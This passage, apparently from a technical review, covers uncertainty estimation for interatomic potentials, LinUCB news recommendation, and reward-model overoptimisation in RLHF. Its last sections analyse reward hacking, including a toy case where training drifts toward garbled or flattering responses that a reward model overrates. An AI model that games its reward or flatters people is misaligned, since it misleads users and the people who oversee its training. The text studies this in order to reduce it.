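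A third set of tests used polyethylene glycol, a chain-like polymer. For chains of two units, the potential became stable after about 80 rounds of DFT with or without the bias, but the bias reduced the number of simulation steps needed to find those configurations by up to a factor of ten. At the highest bias setting, where the extra force averaged a quarter of the ordinary force, the simulations collected so many unphysical configurations that the resulting potential was unstable.

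For chains of four units, biased simulations at 500 K produced 200 configurations that were missing from an ordinary training set. A potential fitted to 750 configurations from ordinary simulations at 500 K had an energy error of 49 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) on similar test configurations and 311 meV on the new ones. Adding 250 configurations from a simulation at 800 K to the training set left the error on the new ones almost unchanged, at 312 meV. Most of the new configurations had hydrogen bonds between the two ends of the molecule. Such bonds are rare because only the ends can form them. The new configurations were low in energy, so a long enough simulation would probably have reached them.

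### How stiff is a prediction?

Most recent potentials are neural networks, which have no exact formula for the predictive variance, but many end in a linear layer that outputs a weighted sum of the numbers computed by earlier layers. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024) use this layer in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*. They derive the uncertainty of a prediction from how much worse the fit to the training data becomes when that prediction is forced to change.

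Let L(w) be the training loss, ŵ the weights that minimise it, and H the matrix of its second derivatives there. Close to ŵ,

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ).

Let g be the gradient of the prediction at x with respect to the weights. To change this prediction by δ, the weights must satisfy gᵀ(w − ŵ) = δ. Among all such weights, those with the lowest loss have w − ŵ proportional to H⁻¹g, and the constraint fixes the factor:

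w − ŵ = H⁻¹g · δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g).

Substituting this into the loss gives

increase in loss = δ² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g).

The rigidity of the prediction is the second derivative of this increase with respect to δ, which is 1/(gᵀH⁻¹g). A prediction is rigid if changing it would make the fit noticeably worse.

If the loss is the negative log posterior of Bayesian linear regression, then H is S_N⁻¹ and g is φ(x), so the reciprocal of the rigidity is the weight variance, φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x). In the example of the line through five points, the weight variance at x = 0 is 0.196, so raising the line by one unit there increases the loss by at least 1/(2 × 0.196) = 2.55. At x = 10, where the weight variance is 10.1, raising the line by one unit can increase the loss by as little as 0.05, because a small change in the slope is enough.

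The same argument applies to all the weights of a neural network, but only approximately, and H would be enormous. A network with 26 million weights has an H with almost 7 × 10¹⁴ entries. Bigi and colleagues therefore keep only the last layer. They treat the last-layer features as φ(x), as if the earlier layers were fixed functions, and calculate

variance = α² φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + ς²I)⁻¹φ(x).

This is the weight variance of a Bayesian linear model whose prior variance is the same for every weight. Here α² takes the place of the noise variance σ², and ς² takes the place of the ridge penalty λ. The method is called last-layer prediction rigidity. It adds up ΦᵀΦ in one pass through the training data, after which each new variance takes about as much computation as one extra layer. Because the method leaves the network unchanged, it also works for networks that someone else has trained.

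The formula does not account for how different training data or a different random start could have changed the features computed by the earlier layers. Bigi and colleagues justify this omission with the theory of very wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes. In their tests, the variances became more accurate as the layers widened, and 50 or more units per layer consistently gave good results.

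They also compared the last-layer method with ensembles of separately trained networks on nine standard regression problems. It did better on two and the ensembles did better on seven, as measured by the negative log density, which was also used in the tests of the relevance vector machine. Several differences were small, and the ensembles required training and running several networks.

### Calibrating the variance with a scale factor

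The factor α² has no independent meaning in a network, unlike σ² in the linear model. Bigi and colleagues chose both α² and ς² by trying values on a validation set, which the network did not train on. In most of their tests, they sorted the validation cases by predicted variance, divided them into bins of 100, and looked for the values that brought the predicted variance closest to the average squared error in each bin.

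Changing α² multiplies every variance by the same number. This can correct variances that are uniformly too small or too large, but it cannot change their order, so it will not help if the last-layer features give a bad prediction a lower variance than a good one.

The factor also has to account for every source of error, which can distort the variance far from the data. Suppose a straight line is fitted to 1,000 observations with noise variance 1 and a flat prior. The average leverage at the training inputs is 0.002, so almost all of the error in predicting a new observation there is noise. Without a separate noise term, α² must be 501 to match the average squared error of 1.002. Ten standard deviations from the mean input, the leverage is 0.101 and the correct predictive variance is 1.10, but multiplying the leverage by α² gives 50.6. The resulting standard deviation of 7.1 is nearly seven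 times too large. This distortion should be smaller for potentials because DFT energies contain little random noise, but a factor calibrated on familiar configurations can still be wrong for very different ones.

In one test, Bigi and colleagues applied the method outside the training data. They trained and calibrated a network on Californian houses far from the ocean, then used it on houses close to the ocean. The predicted variances were clearly larger for the coastal houses and matched the size of the errors.

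### Variances in a universal potential

Universal potentials cover most of the periodic table, so their users often apply them to materials the developers never considered. Malosso, Bigi and colleagues (2026) released three such potentials, called PET-MAD-1.6, alongside *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning*. The potentials cover 102 elements and include last-layer prediction rigidity, with α² chosen using a calibration set. Users can also draw a committee of last-layer weights, much as in hyperactive learning, to see how uncertainty in the energy affects the quantities they calculate from it.

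The developers used the same variance to clean their training data. For some structures, the DFT calculation converges to a wrong solution and gives a wrong energy. They trained a preliminary potential and discarded every structure whose energy error was more than three times the predicted standard deviation. This removed 21,176 of 383,822 structures, or 5.5%. If the errors had been Gaussian with the predicted variance, only about 0.3% would have exceeded the limit.

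The excess could mean that many of the DFT energies were wrong or that the variance was too small for some kinds of structure, and the filter provides no way to tell which. About 96% of the discarded structures came from three artificial groups: isolated pairs of atoms, isolated triplets, and small crystals with two elements placed at random. DFT is often unreliable for such structures, but they are also unlike the realistic materials in the rest of the data, so the potential may have predicted them badly. Malosso and colleagues published the discarded structures, so others can check.

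### Is the last layer enough?

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) tested the last-layer approximation by comparing it with a Bayesian linear model whose feature vector is the gradient of the prediction with respect to every weight in the network. The second model accounts for uncertainty in the earlier layers, at least for small changes in their weights.

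On nine regression problems, the last-layer version had the better negative log density on seven, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The two versions also performed about equally well on image classification, where ensembles of separately trained networks did best. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, Wilson and colleagues measured how well the variance separated correct from incorrect judgements of whether a film review was positive, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

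| | Last layer | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.842 ± 0.015 |
| Time | 0.26 hours | 2.55 hours |
| Memory | 21 GB | 71 GB |

The last-layer version achieved a very similar score in a tenth of the time. However, none of these tests involved interatomic potentials, and the next study found that the last layer of one kind of potential is a poor basis for judging that potential's errors.

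### The GRACE comparison

GRACE is a family of neural-network potentials that builds on the atomic cluster expansion. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (October 2026), Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz compared several ways of detecting extrapolation in these potentials to test their own method, CALM. They hold shares in a company that sells services related to GRACE.

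CALM clusters each element's training atoms by their features. For a new atom, it finds the nearest cluster and calculates the atom's Mahalanobis distance from the cluster's centre. It divides this distance by a threshold near the upper end of the training atoms' distances in that cluster to get a grade. A grade above 1 means that the atom is further from the centre than nearly all the cluster's training atoms. In the released models, 2% to 5% of training atoms have grades above 1.

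Unlike the predictive variance, this grade doesn't estimate how uncertain the weights are. Its features come from earlier in the network than the last layer. CALM takes 7,194 numbers that describe an atom's surroundings, scales them to unit length, and compresses them to 128 with a fixed random projection. It then adds three numbers that record the size of the features before scaling.

D-optimality, an older method, is closer to leverage. In its usual form, it selects as many training environments as there are features, choosing them to maximize the determinant of the matrix whose rows are their feature vectors. It then writes a new environment's feature vector as a weighted sum of these rows. The grade is the largest absolute weight. The sum of the squared weights is the leverage the new environment would have if the selected environments were the entire training set.

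Lysogorskiy and colleagues trained three networks on the same 30,000 structures from OMat24, a large collection of DFT calculations, each from a different random start. They used one network to test the methods that need only a single model, and all three as an ensemble. The in-distribution test set had 547,588 atoms from held-out OMat24 structures, and the out-of-distribution set had 355,848 atoms from SMAX, a data set with more extreme configurations. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the error in the force on an atom. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the atoms by the measure gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

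| Measure | Features | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of forces in a three-model ensemble | – | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| CALM | Scaled to unit length | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CALM | Unscaled | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| CALM | Last layer | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| D-optimality, by cluster | Scaled to unit length | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| D-optimality, by element | Scaled to unit length | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| D-optimality, by element | Last layer | 0.08 | 0.38 |
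| Last-layer prediction rigidity | Last layer | −0.05 | 0.11 |

The ensemble ranked the errors best by a wide margin, but it requires training and running three networks, whereas CALM adds at most about 6% to the time of a simulation. The test also favoured the ensemble because the study ranked force errors, and the ensemble's measure is the disagreement about forces. The other measures describe an atom's surroundings or the uncertainty of an energy. Because the force on an atom also depends on its neighbours' surroundings, averaging the grade over neighbours raised CALM's correlations to 0.50 inside and 0.62 outside, while the ensemble's fell slightly.

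Last-layer prediction rigidity ranked lowest, and inside the training distribution it was no better than chance. This is strong evidence against the method for GRACE, but several features of the test limit how far the result generalizes. Prediction rigidity estimates the uncertainty of a structure's total energy, but the study applied it to single atoms and compared it with errors in forces. A fairer comparison would use the spread of forces over a committee of last-layer weights. The matrix ΦᵀΦ was also close to singular, so the ranking may have depended on directions in which rounding errors matter. PET-MAD uses a different network architecture, in which the last layer may contain more information.

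CALM's own scores are slightly inflated, because Lysogorskiy and colleagues chose the size of the random projection by how well the grade ranked errors on the held-out OMat24 data. In a separate comparison, dividing the atoms into eight clusters per element instead of one raised the correlation moderately, from 0.34 to 0.37 inside and from 0.49 to 0.56 outside. A single ellipsoid can cover empty gaps between groups of training atoms, as it did for the two families of chemicals.

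Atoms with low grades can still have large force errors. Inside the training distribution, 13% of the atoms with a grade of at most 1 had force errors above 0.5 eV/Å, compared with 32% of those with higher grades. Outside it, the figures were 30% and 69%. These errors are large because the three networks had little training data. A released GRACE potential trained on OMat24 did much better on SMAX. Its average error was 0.12 eV/Å for the atoms within the threshold and 8.4 eV/Å for those beyond it, although a few extreme configurations contribute much of the second figure. It flagged 29% of the SMAX atoms, while a potential that had also trained on SMAX flagged 3%.

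The grade also rose for unfamiliar structures and elements in small, controlled experiments. For a potential trained only on aluminium in its usual crystal structure, grades were low for that structure near its normal spacing and high for every version of a different crystal structure. Grades were high around a missing atom and returned to normal within a few atomic layers. Another potential was trained on mixtures of molybdenum with at most 25% tungsten. As Lysogorskiy and colleagues added more tungsten, the grade and the errors rose together, although the two metals have almost the same atomic spacing.

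### Stretched structures with low grades

The unscaled features had the highest correlations of any single-model method, but Lysogorskiy and colleagues rejected them because of a simple test on six elements. They gradually changed the distance between neighbouring atoms in each element's normal crystal structure, from strong compression to a separation of almost 6 Å, the cutoff beyond which the potential ignores other atoms. A useful grade should be low near the normal spacing and high at both extremes. With the unscaled features, the grade failed to flag stretching in all six elements.

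As the atoms move apart, fewer neighbours remain within the cutoff and the features shrink towards zero. In a Bayesian linear model without an intercept, the weight variance would then shrink towards zero too, as it does far from a set of Gaussian bumps. CALM measures distance from the centre of a cluster, so features of zero don't necessarily give a grade of zero, but the grade can still be low. For example, if a single feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training data, a value of 0 is only half a standard deviation from the mean.

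Feature sizes in the training data also differed by many orders of magnitude. Lysogorskiy and colleagues think strongly compressed structures, whose features are very large, widened the fitted distribution so much that it included zero. They have not confirmed this by refitting without those structures.

Scaling each feature vector to unit length removes the spread, but it also discards the information that the features are shrinking. CALM therefore adds the logarithm of the original length as a separate feature. As the length approaches zero, its logarithm becomes a large negative number, far from the training values, so the grade rises. The method then detected both compression and stretching in all six elements. The correlation with force errors outside the training distribution fell from 0.60 to 0.54, so choosing the features by correlation alone would have left the potential unable to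 flag stretched structures.

### Different environments with the same features

Another weakness of GRACE's last layer is that the network calculates its 65 features from only 17 numbers. Apart from rotations of the whole arrangement, the surroundings of an atom with N neighbours can vary in 3N − 3 independent ways. With seven neighbours this is already 18, so 17 numbers cannot in general describe every arrangement uniquely. Different environments can then have the same features, which researchers call feature collapse.

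Lysogorskiy and colleagues searched for different arrangements of an atom's 50 neighbours that give the same last-layer features. They found pairs whose features differed by about one part in a billion, although the neighbours' positions differed by about 5.9 Å on average, even after rotating one arrangement to match the other as closely as possible. With six neighbours, where 17 numbers are enough in principle, the smallest difference in features they found was about a million times larger.

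Any measure that depends only on these features must give both environments the same value. If one of them is common in the training data, the other will also get a low variance, however unusual it is. Neither calibration nor a better distance can prevent this, because the features don't distinguish the two environments. This is probably one reason why CALM does better with the features it uses, taken before the network reduces them to 17 numbers, than with the last layer.

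The examples concern one atom at a time. When the researchers tried to match the features of every atom in a structure at once, starting from a very different arrangement, they either failed or got back the original structure. It is also unclear how often such pairs occur in real simulations. The gradients with respect to earlier weights depend on more than the 17 numbers, so the full-network variance that Wilson and colleagues studied might differ between environments that the last layer cannot distinguish.

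### Collecting data with the grade

Lysogorskiy and colleagues also used CALM for hyperactive learning, replacing the predictive standard deviation with the sum of the atoms' grades. They began with 50 configurations of aluminium and added 200 more from either ordinary or biased simulations. They calculated the energies and forces with a large GRACE potential instead of DFT. They ran the whole experiment twice.

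For liquid aluminium, the average force error was 37.9 meV/Å with the ordinary data and 18.4 meV/Å with the biased data. Below about 700 K, the ordinary data gave slightly better results because they covered that range more densely. Both sets contained the same number of configurations, so better coverage of unusual conditions reduced accuracy somewhat in normal ones.

The drawback was larger for silicon. The biased simulations moved towards strong compression in both runs, and most of the data they collected came from highly compressed crystals. Training on these data still reduced the error for molten silicon at 2,000 K from 687 to 258 meV/Å. Below about 1,500 K, however, the resulting potential was less accurate than the one fitted to ordinary data. Near room temperature, it was less accurate even than the original potential, which was trained on only the first 50 configurations.

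## News recommendation and reward models

In hyperactive learning, scientists first run a simulation to find uncertain configurations and use the finished potential later. A news website has to learn which articles visitors click and get clicks at the same time, because each visitor shown an unfamiliar article could have been shown the one most likely to be clicked. One way to balance the two aims is to add a multiple of the predictive standard deviation to each article's predicted click rate. In language-model training, researchers subtract a similar quantity from the predicted quality of a response, so that training does not favour responses just because their quality is overestimated.

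Whether to add the predictive standard deviation to the estimate or subtract it depends on whether new data will correct an overestimate. If a website shows an article because it overestimated the click rate, visitors click less than predicted, and those data correct the estimate. When a language model is trained against a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human judgements, no new data correct the reward model, so training can keep reinforcing responses that it overrates.

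### LinUCB

In a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several actions after seeing information about the situation. In news recommendation, each round starts with a visitor's feature vector φ and a list of articles. The algorithm shows one article and observes whether the visitor clicks, but never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on the others. Its regret is the expected number of clicks from showing each visitor the best article, minus the expected number from its own choices.

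An algorithm that always shows the article with the highest predicted click rate may never again show a good article that the first few visitors happened to ignore, and so never correct its low estimate. A simple remedy called ε-greedy shows a random article in a small fraction ε of rounds, but in those rounds it picks familiar articles as often as unfamiliar ones.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed an algorithm called LinUCB, short for linear upper confidence bound. It fits a separate ridge regression for each article, with a click counting as 1 and no click as 0. Let Φ contain the feature vectors of the visitors who have seen the article, let y contain their clicks, and let A = ΦᵀΦ + I. The estimated weights are ŵ = A⁻¹Φᵀy, and LinUCB shows the article with the highest value of

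φᵀŵ + α√(φᵀA⁻¹φ).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If the noise variance and the prior variance of each weight both equal α², the ridge penalty is 1, so the posterior mean is ŵ and the posterior covariance is α²A⁻¹. The bonus then equals one posterior standard deviation of the predicted click rate.

### Choosing between two articles

Suppose a site has two articles and describes each visitor by the features (1, 1) for a sports fan or (1, −1) for anyone else. It has shown article A to 200 fans, who clicked 16 times, and to 200 others, who clicked 8 times. It has shown article B to only 20 fans, who clicked once, and to 180 others, who clicked 4 times. Take α = 0.3, which corresponds to a noise variance of 0.09, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% chance of yes.

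The feature vectors for fans and other visitors are perpendicular, so showing an article to other visitors gives no information about fans. After n fans have seen an article, φᵀA⁻¹φ for a fan is 2/(2n + 1). The same formula applies to other visitors, with n counting how many of them have seen the article.

| Visitor | Article | Predicted click rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | A | 0.080 | 0.021 | 0.101 |
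| Fan | B | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.115 |
| Other | A | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| Other | B | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.044 |

A has the higher predicted click rate, but LinUCB shows B to the next fan because so few fans have seen B that it could easily be the better article. If five more fans see B without clicking, its total falls to 0.099 and LinUCB goes back to A. For other visitors, both articles have about the same bonus, so LinUCB chooses the one with the higher predicted click rate.

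Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores by random sampling instead. In the linear version, the algorithm draws weights for each article from their posterior, N(ŵ, α²A⁻¹), and shows the article whose weights give the higher click rate for this visitor. For a fan, A's sampled click rate minus B's has mean 0.031 and standard deviation 0.070, so the algorithm shows B about 33% of the time. LinUCB would show B to every fan until the estimates changed. As more fans see B, its posterior narrows and Thompson sampling explores less.

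### The Yahoo! front page

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on data from a panel of the Yahoo! front page that highlighted one news article at a time. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, Yahoo! had chosen this article at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Each visitor had six features: a constant and five numbers describing their similarity to each of five groups of readers. The researchers used 4.7 million visits to tune the algorithms and about 36 million from a later week to compare them.

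The researchers replayed the recorded visits one at a time. If an algorithm chose the article that the visitor had actually seen, it received the result and learned from it. Otherwise, they skipped the visit. Because Yahoo! had chosen the articles at random, the remaining visits give an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would have performed live, provided that visits are independent draws from the same distribution. With K articles, only about one visit in K is usable.

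The researchers split the traffic into a learning part, where the algorithm explores, and a deployment part, where the site always shows the article with the highest current estimate. The table gives click rates relative to choosing articles at random. The last column shows the results when the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Algorithm | Deployment | Learning | Deployment, 1% of data |
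|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no visitor features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| Confidence bonus, no visitor features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, regression for each article | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, regression for each article | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared between articles | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

LinUCB's click rate in deployment was 12.5% higher than that of ε-greedy without visitor features. Most of this gain came from the features, since ε-greedy with the same regressions was 10.8% better. The bonus mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, LinUCB beat ε-greedy with the same features by about 10%, and sharing weights between articles helped further because clicks on one article then informed estimates for others. The bonus also reduced the clicks lost to exploration, as the learning column shows. Each algorithm had only one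 run on the evaluation data, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful.

### What the regret guarantee assumes

For a fixed set of K articles and d features, Li and colleagues state that the regret after T rounds is at most of order √(KdT), up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles this bound, and the average regret per round approaches zero.

The guarantee assumes that each article's expected click rate is exactly linear in the features. If it isn't, the bonus still shrinks as visits accumulate, so the algorithm can settle on the wrong article for some visitors.

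The confidence bound behind the guarantee also assumes that, given the features, the clicks used to fit an article's weights are independent of each other. An algorithm that chooses its own data can violate this, since earlier clicks determine who sees the article next. The Bayesian posterior formula doesn't have this problem because it holds for any choice of inputs that depends only on past observations. For 95% confidence, the bound gives α = 2.36, about eight times the value in the example. Li and colleagues found this could be too cautious in practice and chose α by testing different values.

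### Reward models and overoptimisation

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. The reward model is usually a language model with a final linear layer that outputs a single number. The developer then trains the main language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

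The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so its scores are imperfect. Overoptimisation occurs when its score keeps rising but the true quality of the responses falls. To measure this without paying people for millions of judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, optimised against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the responses.

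One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed

d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The gold reward rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

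Choosing the highest of many noisy scores doesn't by itself explain the fall in true reward. Suppose true rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and each score adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The highest of 1,000 scores is 4.6 on average, and the true reward of that response is 2.3 on average. The score is about twice the true reward, but the true reward still increases with n. Gao and colleagues point out that some other kind of error must cause the decline.

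The decline can happen if some responses have much less reliable scores than others. Suppose the scores are exact for 99% of responses but contain noise with standard deviation 3 for the remaining 1%. The highest-scoring of 10 responses has a score of about 1.6 and a true reward of about 1.5. Among 100,000 responses, about 1,000 have noisy scores, and one of these almost always scores highest. Its score is about 10, but its true reward averages only 1.0.

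A Bayesian model given which scores were unreliable would multiply those scores by 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, as ridge regression does with noisy observations. It would then select a reliable response with a true reward of about 4.4. Subtracting three standard deviations from each score would lead to the same choice.

If the prior, the noise and the features are all specified correctly, the posterior mean is correct on average even for the response the search selects, so a penalty isn't needed to correct it. Ordinary reward models don't meet these conditions. A penalty may also be useful if a very bad response would do more harm than a very good one would do good.

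### Uncertainty from last-layer features

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated a penalty from the reward model's last-layer features, much as Bigi and colleagues did for interatomic potentials. Let φ be the last-layer features of a prompt and response, and ŵ the trained weights of the final layer, so the predicted reward is φᵀŵ. Let

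M = λI + Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, both preferred and rejected. Suppose the best possible weights w* lie, with high probability, in the ellipsoid

(w* − ŵ)ᵀM(w* − ŵ) ≤ b².

To find the largest error in the predicted reward, multiply and divide by the square root of M:

φᵀ(w* − ŵ) = (M^(−1/2)φ)ᵀ(M^(1/2)(w* − ŵ)).

The product of two vectors in this sense is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The first vector has length √(φᵀM⁻¹φ) and the second has length at most b. The error therefore satisfies

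|φᵀw* − φᵀŵ| ≤ b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ).

This is LinUCB's bonus with b in place of α, except that Zhang and colleagues subtract it instead of adding it. Their full bound also has a term for error in the features. They replace this term with a constant, using theory for infinitely wide networks, and then drop it because a constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses. In a real network, this error may differ between responses, but responses with the same last-layer features always get the same uncertainty.

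### What comparisons can determine

The derivation departs from exact Bayesian linear regression because preference labels aren't noisy measurements of a reward. Each label records only which of two responses someone preferred. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring the first response is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−δᵀw)),  with δ = φ₁ − φ₂.

The posterior is no longer Gaussian, but a Gaussian approximation at its peak has inverse covariance

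H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning and 0.0099 when it gives one a 99% chance. The second comparison therefore adds only about 4% as much information as the first. Because p depends on the fitted weights, which depend on the labels, the covariance also depends on the labels, unlike in the exact model.

H also contains only differences between responses. If both responses in every pair have the same value of some feature, the comparisons cannot determine that feature's weight. The matrix M does not account for this, because it sums the features of individual responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which the differences have no component along one direction, although the features do.

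This can matter a lot. Suppose the data contain 100 pairs of responses with features (1, ½) and (1, −½). The first feature might record whether a response is in full sentences, as all of these are. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of M are 201 and 51. Those of H are 1 and 101 if we leave out the factors p(1 − p) for simplicity. Suppose a new response is not in full sentences and has features (0, ½).

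| Quantity | Variance using M | Variance using H |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the ordinary response (1, ½) | 0.0099 | 1.0025 |
| Reward of the new response (0, ½) | 0.0049 | 0.0025 |
| Difference between their rewards | 0.0050 | 1 |

The comparisons contain no information about whether full sentences are better, so the variance of the difference should stay at its prior value of 1. Only H gives this result. But even H gives the new response a low variance when it scores that response alone, because a weight multiplied by a feature of zero adds nothing. Detecting the problem requires using H to calculate the variance of the difference between the new response and a familiar response to the same prompt.

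### Tests by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with gold reward models of 13 billion parameters and proxies of 7 billion, all based on Meta's LLaMA models from 2023. They used two public datasets: Anthropic HH, which contains dialogues with an assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 30% of the gold model's preferences at random and removed the KL penalty to make overoptimisation severe.

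During standard training, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward eventually fell. The average uncertainty increased with the gap between them and tracked it more closely than the variance across three separate 3-billion-parameter models did, especially on TL;DR. Because the gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow during training, this result is weaker evidence that the uncertainty can identify individual overrated responses.

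A Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 training examples worked about as well on the dialogues, but on the summaries its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

A method called AdvPO uses the uncertainty in training by assuming the worst weights within the ellipsoid. The penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the difference between the average features of the model's responses and those of a set of acceptable reference responses. This penalty is never larger than the average penalty from treating each response separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. In the synthetic test, the gold reward stayed high with AdvPO instead of falling.

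In a separate experiment, they trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting language models on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order. When its verdicts differed or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against standard training | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
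| AdvPO against standard training with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Separate penalty for each response against standard training | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |

AdvPO clearly beat standard training on the summaries, but part of this advantage came from the reference responses. When standard training also used them, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16. Without reference responses (last row), the penalty helped on the summaries, but on the dialogues it won 67 comparisons and lost 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

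### Comparing uncertainty methods

In *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich compared four methods more systematically. The first was a Bayesian linear layer on fixed features, using the matrix H without the factors p(1 − p). The second was an ensemble of 20 small networks on the same features. The third was an ensemble of eight partially retrained language models, and the fourth randomly switched off parts of one model. The researchers trained the reward models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

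The researchers calculated an interval for each response's reward and called a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals didn't overlap. The main score increased with confident correct predictions and decreased with confident mistakes.

The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one dataset. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with fixed features did much better with a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs than with a general-purpose model. This makes sense because a linear layer cannot recover information that the features leave out. Larger models also scored better, but the gains shrank, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

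The intervals extended half a standard deviation either side of the prediction for the Bayesian layer, but two standard deviations for the ensemble of small networks, so standard deviations from different methods aren't directly comparable. Each response also has its own interval, which ignores any error that the two rewards share. In the example with full sentences, this would greatly overstate the uncertainty when comparing two ordinary responses.

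*RewardUQ* used fixed test sets and did not train language models against the rewards. Its rankings therefore show which methods judge existing responses well, but a highly ranked method could still fail during optimisation.

### The size of the penalty

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the bonus and the penalty from closely related formulas. Let r be the uncertain reward of a response, and let β be the coefficient of the KL penalty in training. For the cautious version, imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution of r with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The lowest value the adversary can achieve is

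−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the expectation is exp(−μ/β + v/(2β²)), so the effective reward is

μ − v/(2β).

Reversing both minus signs in the general formula gives μ + v/(2β), which is higher when uncertainty is greater. Hahami and colleagues obtain this version by averaging over the possible rewards, without an adversary. Which version to use depends on whether errors in the reward are a concern.

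The penalty is proportional to the variance, whereas the LinUCB bonus is proportional to the standard deviation. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for a response with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 1.8 for one with a standard deviation of 0.6, so tripling the standard deviation makes the penalty nine times as large.

Two common rules for combining an ensemble of reward models are limiting cases of the general formula. The effective reward approaches the ensemble's average score as β becomes very large, and its lowest score as β approaches zero.

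Hahami and colleagues recommend a default penalty of v/(2β), so that its size doesn't need tuning. This default assumes that the adversary has the same β as the KL penalty, a choice they make for simplicity. It also requires a variance of the right size, which small ensembles estimate poorly. With five members, the estimate has a relative standard error of 71%. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't test how well the default works in training.

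### Errors that the variance misses

Optimisation is a harder test of an uncertainty estimate than a fixed set of examples. On a fixed set, an overestimate with low variance that occurs once in a million responses barely affects the average result. An optimiser searches for overestimated responses, and a variance penalty steers it away only from those with high variance.

Suppose a language model can produce three kinds of response, and the penalty is two standard deviations:

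| Response | Predicted reward | Standard deviation | After penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Garbled | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flattering | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The penalty shifts training from favouring the garbled response to favouring the flattering one, which is better but still worse than the ordinary response. If the human judges or the reward model's features consistently fail to distinguish flattery from quality, more data of the same kind will reduce the standard deviation but not the error.

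Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem for an ensemble of J reward models. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance s, and an independent part of its own, with variance u. The error of the average score then has variance

s + u/J,

whereas the expected disagreement between the models is u(J − 1)/J. With s = u = 0.5 and five models, the error variance is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.4. With 100 models, the error variance is still 0.505. The shared error doesn't affect the disagreement at all.

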